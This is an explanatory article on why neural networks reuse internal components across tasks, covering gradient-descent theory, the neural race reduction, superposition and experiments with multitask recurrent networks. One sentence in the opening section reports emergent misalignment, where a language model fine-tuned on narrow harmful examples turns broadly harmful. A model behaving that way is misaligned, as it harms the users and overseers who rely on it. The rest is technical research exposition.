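# Why neural networks share internal components even when trained to keep things apart

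## What does it mean for a network to share a component while keeping things apart?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Developers usually train one network to tell many things apart, such as a thousand kinds of object or a dozen laboratory tasks. Researchers often find that the network uses the same internal parts for several of these problems. Many networks are later fine-tuned, which means they are trained further on a smaller, more specific dataset, and a change to a shared part can affect everything the network uses it for. A suspected case is emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow domain starts to behave in broadly harmful ways.

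### Weights, activity and training

A network consists of units joined by connections, each with a strength called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and usually passes the total through a fixed curve. A common curve is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The numbers the units produce for an input are the network's activity, and the pattern of activity that encodes the input is the network's representation of it.

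Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work with a network simple enough to write on one line:

h = W₁x, ŷ = W₂h

Here x is the input as a list of numbers, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, h is the activity of the hidden units in the middle, and ŷ is the output. Training needs an objective, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are, which here is half the average squared distance between ŷ and the correct answer. Gradient descent works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times.

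### Where sharing can sit

A component is any internal part of a network with an identifiable function, and it is shared (or reused) when it causally contributes to two or more tasks, categories or behaviours. Components come in several sizes, the smallest being a single weight. A unit is larger, and two tasks can share a unit without sharing any weights, because units can act as mere "wires" that carry signals computed by different weights (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020, *Are Neural Nets Modular?*).

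A network can represent a property as a direction, a line through the space of activity that involves many units, instead of giving it a unit of its own. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which two properties each start with their own unit. Rotating the code by 45 degrees makes both units respond to both properties, but the two directions stay at right angles and no information is lost. Someone who inspected the units one by one would report that the properties share units, even though their directions remain separate.

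Transformers, the networks behind most language models, also have larger parts. An attention head copies information from earlier positions in a text to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block processes each position separately. In a mixture of experts, a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many parallel subnetworks, called experts. Recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at every time step, can also share an attractor, a state or set of states that nearby activity settles into. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) found that tasks that required remembering an angle reused the same ring-shaped attractor, with each point on the ring representing an angle.

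Whether two tasks share components can depend on the size of the components being compared. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) identified the parts of five language models that mattered most for each of six tasks. With one of its two selection methods, an average of 56% of the heads and MLP blocks selected for either of two tasks were selected for both. For individual units inside the MLP blocks, the overlap was close to zero for nearly every pair of tasks.

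### Distinct outputs do not require separate insides

The objective above depends on the network's output but not directly on its hidden activity h, and many different patterns of hidden activity can produce the same output. For example, if we replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, the hidden activity changes from h to Qh but every output stays the same. Braun and colleagues showed a similar freedom in a ReLU network that classified handwritten digits. They rearranged its hidden activity on 1,024 images to form a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted labels across the training set. In their linear networks, however, if a solution is maximally robust to small random errors in the weights, the training data alone determine how similar its hidden activity is for different inputs.

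Suppose a network must give each of 16 objects its own label, and there is one object for each combination of four colours and four shapes. The network could use 16 private detectors, one per object, or eight shared ones, four for the colours and four for the shapes. With the shared detectors, a blue square activates "blue" and "square", a pair that no other object activates, so the network can still tell it apart from the others.

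The label is also easy to read out if each object's output is the sum of its two detectors. When the blue square appears, its own output is 2, the outputs of the six objects with the same colour or shape are 1, and the other nine are 0. The largest output is always the right one, so an objective that checks only which output is largest gives this network the same score as the one with private detectors.

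Breaking or changing a shared detector affects every object that uses it. Losing a private detector affects only one object, but if the shared "blue" detector fails, all four blue objects become ambiguous. For example, the network can't tell a blue square from any other square whose colour is missing.

Real networks can differ in the same way. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. The network found by an open-ended evolutionary search came close to having a single reusable part for each regularity in the picture. The network trained by gradient descent had several disconnected pieces doing the same work, which the paper likens to spaghetti code full of copy-pasted logic.

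### What pushes towards separation

A separation pressure is anything in the objective, the data or the architecture that rewards keeping tasks or categories distinct. Such pressures differ a good deal in how far they reach into the network, as the 16 objects show:

- Distinct labels ask only that the right output be the largest. Eight shared detectors are enough.
- Separate outputs give each task a channel of its own. Turner and Barak, in *The Simplicity Bias in Multi-Task RNNs*, note that this actually loosens the constraint on the inside. Two tasks that use one common output must have different internal states whenever their answers differ, whereas tasks with separate outputs may use the same states or different ones.
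- A demand that irrelevant outputs stay at zero is stricter. The six outputs that reach 1 for a blue square now count as errors. No weighted sum of the eight detectors removes all such errors, but subtracting 1 and applying a ReLU does, so a nonlinear readout can absorb the demand and leave the detectors shared. Turner and Barak's networks had a linear readout, and there the demand fell on the internal states.
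- Penalties on similarity act on the representation directly. Two blue objects have one of their two active detectors in common. A penalty on that resemblance favours private detectors, which have no such overlap.
- Routing to different experts separates the machinery and leaves its content open. Experts that handle different blue objects could each learn a "blue" detector.
- The need to single out one object among distractors arises when one network describes an object and another must pick it from a line-up. "Blue, square" works as a message, and so does an arbitrary name for each of the 16.

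### Two reasons for overlap

The "blue" detector serves four objects because all four are blue and need the same computation. Unrelated concepts can also overlap because the network has run short of room. In superposition, a network packs more concepts into a layer than the layer has dimensions, so their directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small trained networks, one of which arranged five concepts as a pentagon in a plane.

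Shi and colleagues work through a case with two concepts and one dimension. The variables f₁ and f₂ are each 1 when their concept is present and 0 otherwise, and the network stores only their difference, h = f₁ − f₂. Applying a ReLU to h recovers the first concept, and applying it to −h recovers the second. The scheme fails only when both concepts are present, because h is then 0, just as it is when neither is present. If each concept appears independently in 1% of inputs, both appear in one input in 10,000. A linear readout does much worse, explaining at most half of the variance in either concept, however rare they are. Superposition therefore depends on concepts that seldom occur together and on a nonlinear step that removes the interference.

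*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in terms of geometry. Marine biology and abstract algebra might share dimensions because texts almost never mention both, while the days of the week might share them because the network needs to represent their cyclic order. The distinction matters for editing a network. Changing a component that does a shared computation should affect whatever needs that computation, and an observer has some hope of guessing what that is. A change along a superposed direction could disturb a concept that seems unrelated to the one being edited.

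One way to test whether a network shares components because its resources are limited is to train a larger one. Driscoll's group expected limited resources to explain some of the sharing they saw, so they trained networks nearly ten times as large and removed the noise. These networks still shared attractors and other dynamical patterns, which the group takes as evidence that limited resources were not the cause.

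### Measuring overlap

The most literal measure of sharing counts the weights that two tasks both use. Csordás and colleagues freeze a trained network and learn an on-off mask for each task, which keeps the weights that the task needs and switches off the rest. They compare two masks using intersection over union (IoU), which divides the number of weights in both masks by the number in either, and intersection over minimum (IoMin), which divides it by the size of the smaller mask. These measures can differ widely when one task uses many more weights than the other. In one of their experiments, multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. If multiplication had used every addition weight, IoMin would have been 1, but IoU only about 0.26.

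Other measures are based on activity. Turner and Barak trained a linear classifier to tell from a network's internal state which of two tasks it was performing. If the classifier fails, the tasks occupy much the same region of activity space. Similarity indices compare whole sets of representations. A popular one is CKA (centred kernel alignment), from *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), which calls measuring similarity "an ill-defined problem". The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a demonstration that illustrates the problem, in which moving the representation of a single input drove the CKA between two otherwise identical sets almost to zero, although the classes remained just as separable.

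Transfer is a more practical measure. In *Representation Alignment in Neural Networks*, Imani, Hu and White (2021) took the last hidden layer of a network trained on one task and fitted a new linear model to it for another. The features helped when the new task's labels varied along the directions in which the layer's activity varied most, and hindered when this alignment fell. But the new linear model can use information that the original network never used, so good transfer shows that a representation is useful for both tasks, not that one component performs both.

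### Why sharing needs an intervention

None of these measures show whether the shared part affects the network's output. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, tested this on directions for 50 concepts in four language models. A standard way to find a direction is a linear probe, a classifier that reads a property off the network's activity. They found that probes often pick directions with little effect on the output. Pushing activity along a direction works only if the later layers are sensitive to it, the context already gives the concept's words some probability, and the direction points the right way in that context. Low sensitivity cut the effect by 84%, and a poorly aligned direction could even suppress the concept it encoded.

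*Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator* (Hazelden, 2026) gives a starker example with two variables, x and y. In one system y feeds into x, and in the other it does not. Both systems have the same eigenvalues, the numbers that govern growth and decay. If y starts at zero it stays there, so the connection has no effect and the two systems produce exactly the same activity unless y is nudged.

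Researchers therefore intervene by removing a component or replacing its activity with its activity on another input. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, used replacement on GPT-2 Medium, an older language model. One task was to name the person receiving a gift, and the other was to recall the colour of an object from a list. Of the 32 attention heads that mattered most for each task, 25 were the same. They then adjusted four heads so that the colour task ran more like the gift task, and accuracy on colours rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. The later heads also changed as expected from the gift task, which is much stronger evidence of a common procedure than the number of shared heads.

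Li and Subramani point out that such counts can include parts that matter to two tasks only because every task needs them. Removing the heads and MLP blocks important for one task lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's set did. For individual units, the gap was 29.4 points. (Their second selection method gave gaps of 5.4 and 26.8 points.) Removing the sets still usually did more damage than removing random parts of the same number and type, so the parts were important but not specific to one task. A good test for a shared procedure should therefore include an unrelated task that the model can still do after the removal. Merullo's group partly address the problem by comparing their circuit for the gift task with one from earlier work. The earlier circuit, for judging which number is greater in a smaller GPT-2, has essentially no heads in common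 with it.

Even a successful swap may not show which step the tasks share. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports that a symbolic task and a natural-language version of it use some of the same heads, but both tasks end in a yes-or-no answer. The shared heads might weigh the evidence in both tasks, or they might only help produce the answer.

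## Why does gradient descent favour shared components?

An objective that checks only which output is largest scores the two 16-object networks equally, so it can't explain why training would end with the shared detectors. The main theoretical explanation is that a weight used by several tasks grows faster than a weight used by only one, because it gets a correction from each task. Little error is left by the time the slower weights have grown.

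### A small example

Take a network with a single input, always equal to 1, and n tasks that each have their own output and the same target s. The network can reach the target in two ways. The shared path multiplies the input by a first-layer weight a, which all tasks use, and then by a weight bᵢ that belongs to task i. The private path for task i has two weights of its own, cᵢ and dᵢ. The output for task i is the sum of both paths:

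ŷᵢ = a bᵢ + cᵢ dᵢ

The objective is half the sum of the squared errors. While the weights are tiny, every output is close to zero and every error is close to s. Gradient descent with very small steps then changes the weights at these rates, where a prime marks a rate of change:

a′ = s (b₁ + … + bₙ), bᵢ′ = s a

cᵢ′ = s dᵢ, dᵢ′ = s cᵢ

If all the bᵢ are equal, the first line gives a″ = n s² a, so the shared path grows like e^(s√n·t). The second line gives e^(s·t) for a private path. The shared path's growth rate is √n times higher because a collects one term from every task.

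With n = 4, s = 1 and all weights starting at 0.001, the shared path grows at rate 2 and the private paths at rate 1. Under these equations, at t = 3.5, a is about 1.6 and each bᵢ is about 0.8, while the private weights have only reached 0.03. The gap in output is even wider because each path's output is a product of two weights, so a private path supplies only about 0.1% of the target.

The early equations stop being accurate once the shared path gets close to the target, because the remaining error drives all the growth and that error is now shrinking. The private weights depend on the same error, so they stall at about 0.03. Solving the full equations for n = 4 and s = 1 gives the final split between the two paths:

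| Starting value of every weight | Output from the shared path | Output from the private path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 38% |

When the weights start at 0.5, no path clearly dominates. Each path supplies a quarter of the target before training begins, and training ends before any weight has doubled, so the faster-growing path has little time to get ahead.

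Shared components can also lose their advantage if the private weights start out larger. If the private weights start at 0.03 and the shared ones at 0.001, the private paths end up supplying 56% of the output. Uneven starting weights are therefore one possible reason some networks learn the same operation twice.

The factor √n applies only if the tasks also need the same thing from the input. If two tasks depend on two unrelated inputs, a shared first-layer neuron has to grow in two directions at once, and it does so at rate s, no faster than a private one. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) includes a simulation of this case in which one task came up nine times as often as the other. A network with one neuron learned mainly the frequent task, while in a network with two, each task had its own neuron.

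### The neural race reduction

*The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) works out the same effect for a much larger family of networks, called gated deep linear networks. Each layer adds up its weighted inputs without applying a nonlinear function such as the ReLU. On-off gates determine which layers and connections are active for a given input, which lets the network as a whole compute nonlinear functions. A ReLU unit works in a similar way, since max(0, wx) equals wx multiplied by a gate that is 1 when wx is positive and 0 otherwise. But a ReLU unit's gate depends on its own weights, whereas Saxe and his co-authors set the gates in advance as part of the data.

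A path is a chain of connections from an input to an output. Under gradient descent, the change in any weight matrix is a sum with one term for each path through it. Each term contains the error at the end of that path, multiplied by the other weights along the path. So a matrix on more paths learns faster, other things being equal.

The main example is a routing task. The network has M groups of input neurons and M groups of output neurons, and each of the M² tasks is to carry a pattern from one input group to one output group while ignoring the rest. The correct mapping is the same for every pair. A signal passes through an input layer belonging to its group, a hidden layer, and an output layer belonging to the target group. The hidden layer can be fully shared or contain a separate path for each task, and both arrangements can reach zero training error.

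To compare them, Saxe and colleagues let P be the number of tasks that run through the same hidden weights. P = 1 means no sharing and P = M² means full sharing. When all M² tasks are trained, learning reduces to two equations for each independent pattern in the data:

τ B₁′ = (√P / M²) · B₂B₁ · [S − B₂B₁²D]

τ B₂′ = (P / M²) · B₁² · [S − B₂B₁²D]

B₁ is the strength of the input and output weights for that pattern, and B₂ is the strength of the hidden weights. S measures how strongly the inputs predict the targets, D measures how much the inputs vary, and τ sets the time scale. The term in brackets is the remaining error. P appears only in the factors at the front, so more sharing speeds up learning in every layer. With M = 10, going from no sharing to full sharing multiplies the first factor by 10 and the second by 100.

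If a network contains both shared and private paths, they all reduce the same error, and the paths that share most remove it first. This is the "race" in the paper's title. With full sharing, the hidden weights should also change √M times as much as the input and output weights. Simulations with M = 7 matched this prediction well, particularly for the strongest patterns.

Gradient descent favours the shared path only when there are enough tasks. The researchers varied how many output groups they trained with each input group, then tested the untrained pairs. A network can handle an untrained pair if the pair's input layer produces the same code as the other input layers and its output layer has learned to decode it. Private paths don't allow this. In simulations with M = 10, sharing dominated reliably once the researchers trained about 40% of the pairs.

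They found roughly the same threshold with real images. They built 10,000 tasks from handwritten digits by scrambling the pixels and the labels in 100 ways each, and 1,600 tasks from small photographs by rotating the images and scrambling the labels. A separately trained network processed the photographs first. Accuracy on untrained pairs caught up with accuracy on trained ones at about 40%. When they added a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of removing them, to the digit networks, accuracy caught up at about 25%. The threshold is thus an experimental result that varies with the network, and the equations don't set it at 40%.

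### Small and large starting weights

Saxe's group also repeated the routing task with starting weights of different sizes. The networks learned the trained pairs at every size they tried, but only those with small starting weights could handle untrained pairs. In these networks, the same pattern produced nearly the same hidden activity whichever input group it arrived on. With large starting weights, each group kept its own random code from before training, and the output layers learned to read those codes separately for each pair.

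Researchers call these two regimes rich and lazy. In the rich regime, training changes what the hidden units respond to, which is why it is also called feature learning. In the lazy regime, each weight moves very little, but the small changes add up to a large change in the output. The network then behaves almost as if it were linear in its weights:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here θ stands for all the weights, θ₀ for their starting values, and ∇f for how much the output changes when each weight changes slightly. The starting weights fix ∇f, so they also fix the features the network can use. A shared path can't gain an advantage by growing, because nothing inside the network grows much.

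Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, show both regimes in one small network. They trained 200 ReLU units to imitate a network with only three, and varied only a multiplier on the output. With a multiplier of 0.1, the units' weights grew and clustered around the three directions the smaller network used. With a multiplier of 30, the weights barely moved, though the error still fell. They also cite evidence that language model fine-tuning happens in a nearly linear regime. If so, fine-tuning would mostly work with components that earlier training had built.

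Small starting weights are not quite enough for feature learning, because the balance between layers matters too. In the example above, suppose that a private path starts with c = 3 and d = 0.001, so that its output is close to zero. If it trains alone on a target of 1, it ends with c = 3.02 and d = 0.33, so nearly all the change is in d. In *From Lazy to Rich*, Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024) solved the training dynamics exactly for two-layer linear networks with this kind of imbalance. They describe the imbalance with a number λ, defined by W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ = λI, which stays constant during training. Networks with λ = 0 learn features, and a large positive or negative λ moves them towards the lazy regime.

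The effect of starting weights also appears in nonlinear networks. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) reports a test on exclusive-or (XOR), where the answer is yes if exactly one of two conditions holds. The researchers left part of the input space out of training. Networks with small starting weights gave the right answers there, while lazy networks did not.

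### Why the benefit of sharing is not its cause

There is also a much older argument for sharing, which is about data. Baxter (2019), in *Learning Model Bias*, a paper from the mid-1990s that went online much later, considers n tasks that share a common first part with W_R weights, followed by an output part with W_O weights for each task. The number of examples that each task needs in order to generalise well scales roughly as

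W_O + W_R / n

because every task's examples help to train the common part. If the common part has 900 weights and each output part has 100, a task learned alone needs examples in proportion to 1,000, and one of nine tasks learned together needs them in proportion to 200, five times fewer. The saving can be anywhere between nothing and a factor of n. It is small when the output parts contain most of the weights, since the tasks are then nearly independent.

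Baxter tested this on functions that depend only on how many ones appear in a string of ten bits. A network trained on 131 examples of one such function generalised perfectly, but its hidden representation did not separate strings with two, three and four ones, because computing that function did not require it. A network trained on 13 functions, with 31 examples of each, grouped the strings correctly by their number of ones.

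This shows why sharing is useful, but it doesn't explain why training produces it. Baxter's networks had a common part by design, so the theorem doesn't cover the choice between shared and private paths. Gradient descent also responds only to training errors, which either kind of path can remove completely in the example above. In the experiments with starting weights, all the networks had the same tasks, data and architecture, so sharing would have helped them equally, but only those with small starting weights developed it.

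### What the theory assumes

The exact equations of the neural race depend on several conditions. The data for different paths must break down into the same independent patterns, and the weights must line up with those patterns. In the routing task, the weights for different groups must also start at roughly equal strength, and every pair of groups must require the same mapping. Simulations that began with small random weights, which don't line up with the patterns or start at exactly equal strength, stayed close to the predictions, so small departures from those two conditions don't seem to matter much. In the image experiments, each group had its own scrambling or rotation, so the mapping differed between pairs, but the networks still learned to handle untrained pairs. The equations also depend on gates chosen by the researcher, which is a more serious gap because it leaves open how an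 ordinary network would arrive at them.

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, narrow this gap for ReLU networks. They look for a gated linear network that produces the same outputs as a given ReLU network throughout training, and then read the gates off it. In one test, a network could separate two classes either with a straight boundary or by treating the data as an XOR problem. The ReLU network learned whichever solution was faster to learn in the gated networks. It switched to the XOR solution when half the distance between the classes fell below about 0.82, although the simpler straight boundary would have worked at any distance above zero.

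In a second test, closer to multitask learning, Jarvis and colleagues gave a network an object and one of three contexts. The network had to list the object's properties, some of which applied in every context and some in only one. The trained ReLU network behaved like one path that was always active plus three paths that were each active in two contexts. None of its neurons was specific to a single context. A gated network with one path per context learned more slowly and did not match the ReLU network's error curve. With four and five contexts, each path other than the always-active one served all contexts but one, so reuse increased with the number of contexts.

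The reuse in these networks is less tidy than a shared "blue" detector. Each partly shared path also produces wrong outputs in some contexts, and the other paths learn to cancel them, so damage to one path disrupts the cancellation. The method gives insight only when a few paths can describe the network. When the researchers added a second hidden layer, the weights lined up with the data at different times in different runs, which violates an assumption of the theory. Typical runs still matched the gated network closely, and the first layer was shared across all contexts.

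A neuron used in several contexts may carry separate directions for each. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) describes recurrent networks that receive noisy evidence about motion and colour and must report one or the other. Its method looks for groups of directions instead of neurons. Removing the motion directions impaired decisions about motion but not colour, and the reverse held for the colour directions.

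### Where nonlinear networks depart from the theory

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study sharing at the level of directions. Suppose that the inputs are red or blue and square or round. One direction separates square from round among the red objects, and another does so among the blue ones. The cosine similarity of the two directions, α, is 1 if the network uses the same shape direction for both colours. In a two-layer linear network, α ends at

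α = (1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

where νₓ and ν_y compare the strength of the particular combinations of shape and colour with the strength of shape alone, in the inputs and in the targets. If the targets treat shape independently of colour, ν_y is 0 and α ends at 1.

The starting weights don't affect this final value. Under conditions that are common in practice, however, α first rises above it, and smaller starting weights bring the peak closer to 1. This kind of sharing can therefore be temporary in principle, but smaller starting weights also keep α near its peak for longer, and training may well stop before α falls. In small convolutional networks trained on images of coloured shapes, larger starting weights led to a lower peak, as predicted.

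For ReLU networks, Yang and colleagues find that the inputs matter more and the targets less. Even with ν_y = 0, their theory predicts a common direction only when νₓ is at most 1. If combinations of shape and colour dominate the inputs, α approaches −1, so the shape directions for red and blue objects are opposite. Labels that treat shape separately are then not enough to produce a shared shape direction.

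Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, study where training ends up rather than how fast it gets there. They ask which solution that fits the data has the smallest total squared weight. For two tasks, a feature with strengths β₁ and β₂ needs a squared weight proportional to √(β₁² + β₂²). On this scale, one feature that serves both tasks at strength 1 needs about 1.41, while two separate features need 2. In the four-task example above, the shared solution has a total squared weight of 4 and the private one has 8. Standard weight decay penalises squared weights, so it also favours sharing. For ReLU networks without weight decay, Lippl and Lindsey treat the smallest-weight solution as a reasonable guide to what gradient descent finds from small starting weights, but they don't prove it.

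Their results also suggest that a ReLU network will share a feature between two tasks only if both need almost exactly the same one. Even when the two tasks' features had a cosine similarity of 0.9, the theory predicted that a network trained on both tasks at once would use different units for each. In their experiments with such features, training on both tasks helped only when there was little data for the main one.

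Recurrent networks share attractors across related tasks, and *KPFlow* (2025) reports that in 20 such networks the updates for related tasks were aligned from the start of training. But learning in recurrent networks often involves bifurcations, which are sudden changes in which a stable state appears or disappears. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (Hazelden and Shea-Brown, 2026) shows that near a bifurcation, almost all learning can pass through one or two directions of activity. Tasks that benefit from movement in those directions improve together while others slow down or get worse, an effect that the linear theory of the race does not include.

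Explicit penalties on weights can also change how much a network shares. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on five related arithmetic rules. They scored how strongly the influence of important weights was concentrated on a single rule. In the deepest of the three blocks of weights they scored, a strong penalty on the absolute size of the weights raised the median score from 0.28 to 0.88. The first block remained comparatively unspecialised, so even these networks kept shared computation near the input. A penalty on squared weights produced much less specialisation in the deeper layers.

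Simon's group describes the current theory of nonlinear networks as a set of solvable cases that each explain some of the networks' behaviour, without a common framework. The race is one such case. It gives a clear reason to expect sharing when tasks need the same features and the starting weights are small and balanced, but it can't yet predict how much of a large network two tasks will share.

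## What do networks trained on several tasks share?

Theory predicts sharing when tasks need the same features, but tasks often have other things in common, such as inputs, outputs and timing, and any of these could make a network's activity look alike across tasks. Turner and Barak removed most of this ambiguity by giving every task its own input and output channels and making the tasks' statistics identical.

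### Two tasks with separate channels

Their networks were recurrent, and their activity followed the rule

h(t+1) = tanh(W h(t) + W_in u(t) + b)

Here h(t) is the hidden activity at step t, u(t) is the input, W and W_in are the recurrent and input weights, and b is a constant for each unit. The tanh function keeps every unit's activity between −1 and 1. The outputs are weighted sums of h.

In each task, the network received brief pulses of varying size, separated by gaps with no input, and the tasks differed in what the output had to do during the gaps. To hold one of two values, a network can use two fixed points, which are states that activity stays in once it arrives. To produce a rhythm, it can use a limit cycle, a loop that activity keeps going round. To hold any value within a range, it can use a line attractor, a continuous line of fixed points. A plane attractor extends this to two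 dimensions.

Turner and Barak trained 30 networks on pairs of these tasks, with only one task active in each trial. In the "gated" setting, the objective scored only the active task's output. In the "orthogonal" setting, the inactive task's output had to stay at zero.

In the gated setting, the two tasks used much the same region of activity space, and a linear classifier failed to separate their activity in nearly all networks. Tasks that needed the same kind of attractor overlapped completely. Even a limit cycle and a pair of fixed points, which can't be identical, ended up close together. In the orthogonal setting, each task had its own attractor, and the networks had more unstable modes than the gated networks for every combination of tasks. An unstable mode is a pattern of activity that the recurrent weights amplify, and it corresponds to an eigenvalue of W with a magnitude above 1.

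A single unit can show why the two settings differ. Suppose its activity follows h(t+1) = tanh(w h(t)). If w is below 1, any activity fades to zero. If w is 1.5, zero becomes unstable and activity settles at either +0.86 or −0.86, so one unstable mode can store one yes-or-no value. In the gated setting, two yes-or-no tasks can share this pair of states. A "yes" pulse from either task pushes the unit to +0.86, and each output reads the unit through its own weight. While task A is active, task B's output also has a value, but that value does not affect the objective.

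In the orthogonal setting, that value is an error. Task B's output would have to be zero at both states while A is active, and nonzero at the same two states while B is active. No readout of this one unit can do both, so the network needs a second mode. Turner and Barak found this pattern in networks trained on two to six yes-or-no tasks. The gated networks had one unstable mode however many tasks there were, while in the orthogonal networks the number of unstable modes grew in proportion to the number of tasks. It also grew in a third setting, where the tasks ran at the same time and the network had to hold all their values.

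### How the first attractor draws in the second task

Turner and Barak explain the overlap by the order in which attractors form:

1. At the start of training, zero is the only stable state. A pulse from either task dies away.
2. The errors change the recurrent weights until zero becomes unstable and new stable states appear away from it.
3. Pulses from both tasks now lead to these states. Once a pulse is over, the recurrent weights determine where activity goes, and they are the same for both tasks.
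4. If both tasks' errors can fall while their activity stays in these states, little error remains to drive the formation of another attractor.
5. If the second task does need its own attractor, it tends to form close to the first. The gradient for the weight from unit j to unit i is proportional to unit j's activity, so the weights change most along patterns that the network already produces.

To check this account, they tracked the attractors during training in networks whose recurrent weights had only two modes. When two yes-or-no tasks ran at once, the first eigenvalue passed 1 and a pair of fixed points appeared. Later the second eigenvalue passed 1 and another pair appeared, giving the four states needed to store two yes-or-no values. The error dropped at each step. In the gated setting, a single step solved both tasks. This resembles the neural race, because whatever forms first removes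 the error that would have driven an alternative to form.

Networks that had already learned separate attractors in the orthogonal setting kept them when training continued in the gated setting with added noise. Separate attractors are therefore a workable solution to the gated problem, and nothing drives gradient descent to merge them once the error is low. Sharing in the gated setting is a bias of training from scratch, since neither the task nor the architecture forces it.

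This result also complicates the paper's own suggestion that a modular representation indicates some constraint on the architecture. The retrained networks had separate attractors even though neither their current objective nor their architecture required them. To explain why a network keeps two tasks apart, an observer would need to know how it was trained earlier.

### Where tasks sit on a shared attractor

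Tasks that share an attractor can use different parts of it. Turner and Barak trained networks on six tasks, each requiring the network to hold a different function of the last pulse v: v, v², v⁴, 1 − v, (1 − v)² and (1 − v)⁴. All six tasks shared one line attractor, and Turner and Barak examined which tasks would use the same points on it.

One possibility is that tasks with similar outputs sit together. Another is that tasks with similar steepness do, where the difference in steepness between two functions φ₁ and φ₂ is

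∫ (|φ₁′(v)| − |φ₂′(v)|)² dv

These measures can give very different results. For v between 0 and 1, the average squared difference between v and 1 − v is 1/3, but their difference in steepness is zero. Between v and v², the average squared difference is 1/30, but the difference in steepness is 1/3. In the trained networks, steepness predicted overlap better. The relationship was imperfect in networks trained on six tasks and much stronger in those trained on two.

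The readout can turn a stored v into 1 − v by reversing its weights and adding a constant, so both tasks can use exactly the same states. It can't turn evenly spaced states into v², because v² changes slowly for small pulses and quickly for large ones, so the states for large pulses have to be further apart. Tasks with quite different answers can therefore share internal states, while tasks with similar answers can use different ones.

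### Tasks built from common steps

Turner and Barak deliberately used simple tasks. Laboratory tasks for animals have several steps, such as noticing a stimulus, remembering it and responding, and different tasks combine these steps differently. Earlier researchers had trained a single recurrent network on 20 such tasks and found that its units formed clusters. Silencing one cluster harmed only the tasks that shared a particular computation. Driscoll and colleagues set out to explain why the damage was so selective.

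Researchers trained networks on 15 tasks that used the same set of channels. The inputs were a stimulus, a signal for when to respond, and a rule input that identified the task. In one pair of tasks, the network received a direction, stored it, and then responded either in that direction ("pro") or in the opposite one ("anti").

To test whether two tasks use the same fixed point, the researchers blended their rule inputs, u_A and u_B:

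(1 − α) u_A + α u_B

They raised α from 0 to 1 in small steps and followed the fixed point. If it moved smoothly from its position in task A to its position in task B, they counted it as shared. In the pro and anti tasks, the two rules put an unstable fixed point, which repels activity, in different positions, so the same stimulus sent activity to different places. After that, both tasks used the same ring of fixed points to remember the response direction and then produce it. The tasks differed almost only in where activity entered the ring.

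Two other tasks required the network to judge whether two directions belonged to the same category. The network used the same two fixed points for both tasks, one for each category, and did not store the exact direction.

The method detected nothing shared between some tasks. For example, one task required a delayed response in the direction opposite the stimulus, and another required an immediate response towards it. As the researchers blended the two tasks' rule inputs, the relevant fixed point jumped instead of moving smoothly. A different route between the two rule inputs might still connect the fixed points, so the method gives better evidence for sharing than against it.

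Common channels are neither necessary for sharing between tasks nor enough to produce it. Turner and Barak found sharing without common channels, and Driscoll's group found tasks that had common channels but did not share. A common response channel might still have encouraged two tasks in Driscoll's networks to use the same states.

Driscoll's group also silenced clusters of units to test whether the tasks depended on the shared parts. One cluster was most active during delayed responses. During the memory period, the ring lies in a direction that doesn't affect the output, and it normally rotates into one that does when the network responds. Silencing the cluster largely prevented this rotation and reduced performance only on tasks with a delayed response. The fixed points that those tasks used while the stimulus was present barely moved. Another cluster was most active in the anti tasks,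 and silencing it had little effect on the fixed points of the pro tasks.

### Learning a new task from old parts

If tasks consist of reusable steps, a network that has learned the steps should learn a new combination without new recurrent weights. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on every task except one, which required remembering a direction and responding in the opposite direction. They then froze everything and trained only a new rule input, which has one weight per unit, and this was enough for the networks to learn the omitted task.

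Training beforehand on two tasks worked about as well as training on all 14, provided one involved responding in the opposite direction and the other involved memory. When neither task involved the opposite direction, learning was slow and varied between networks. These networks formed a new stimulus-processing pattern but still reused the existing memory. Performance on two of the matching tasks, which had a step unlike any in the other tasks, never reached the level achieved with full training.

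In the 20-task network, even this small amount of training was sometimes unnecessary. The researchers added the rule input for responding in the opposite direction to the input for a delayed response, then subtracted the input for an ordinary response. Given this combined input, the network responded in the opposite direction after a delay. The same arithmetic failed for a family of matching tasks.

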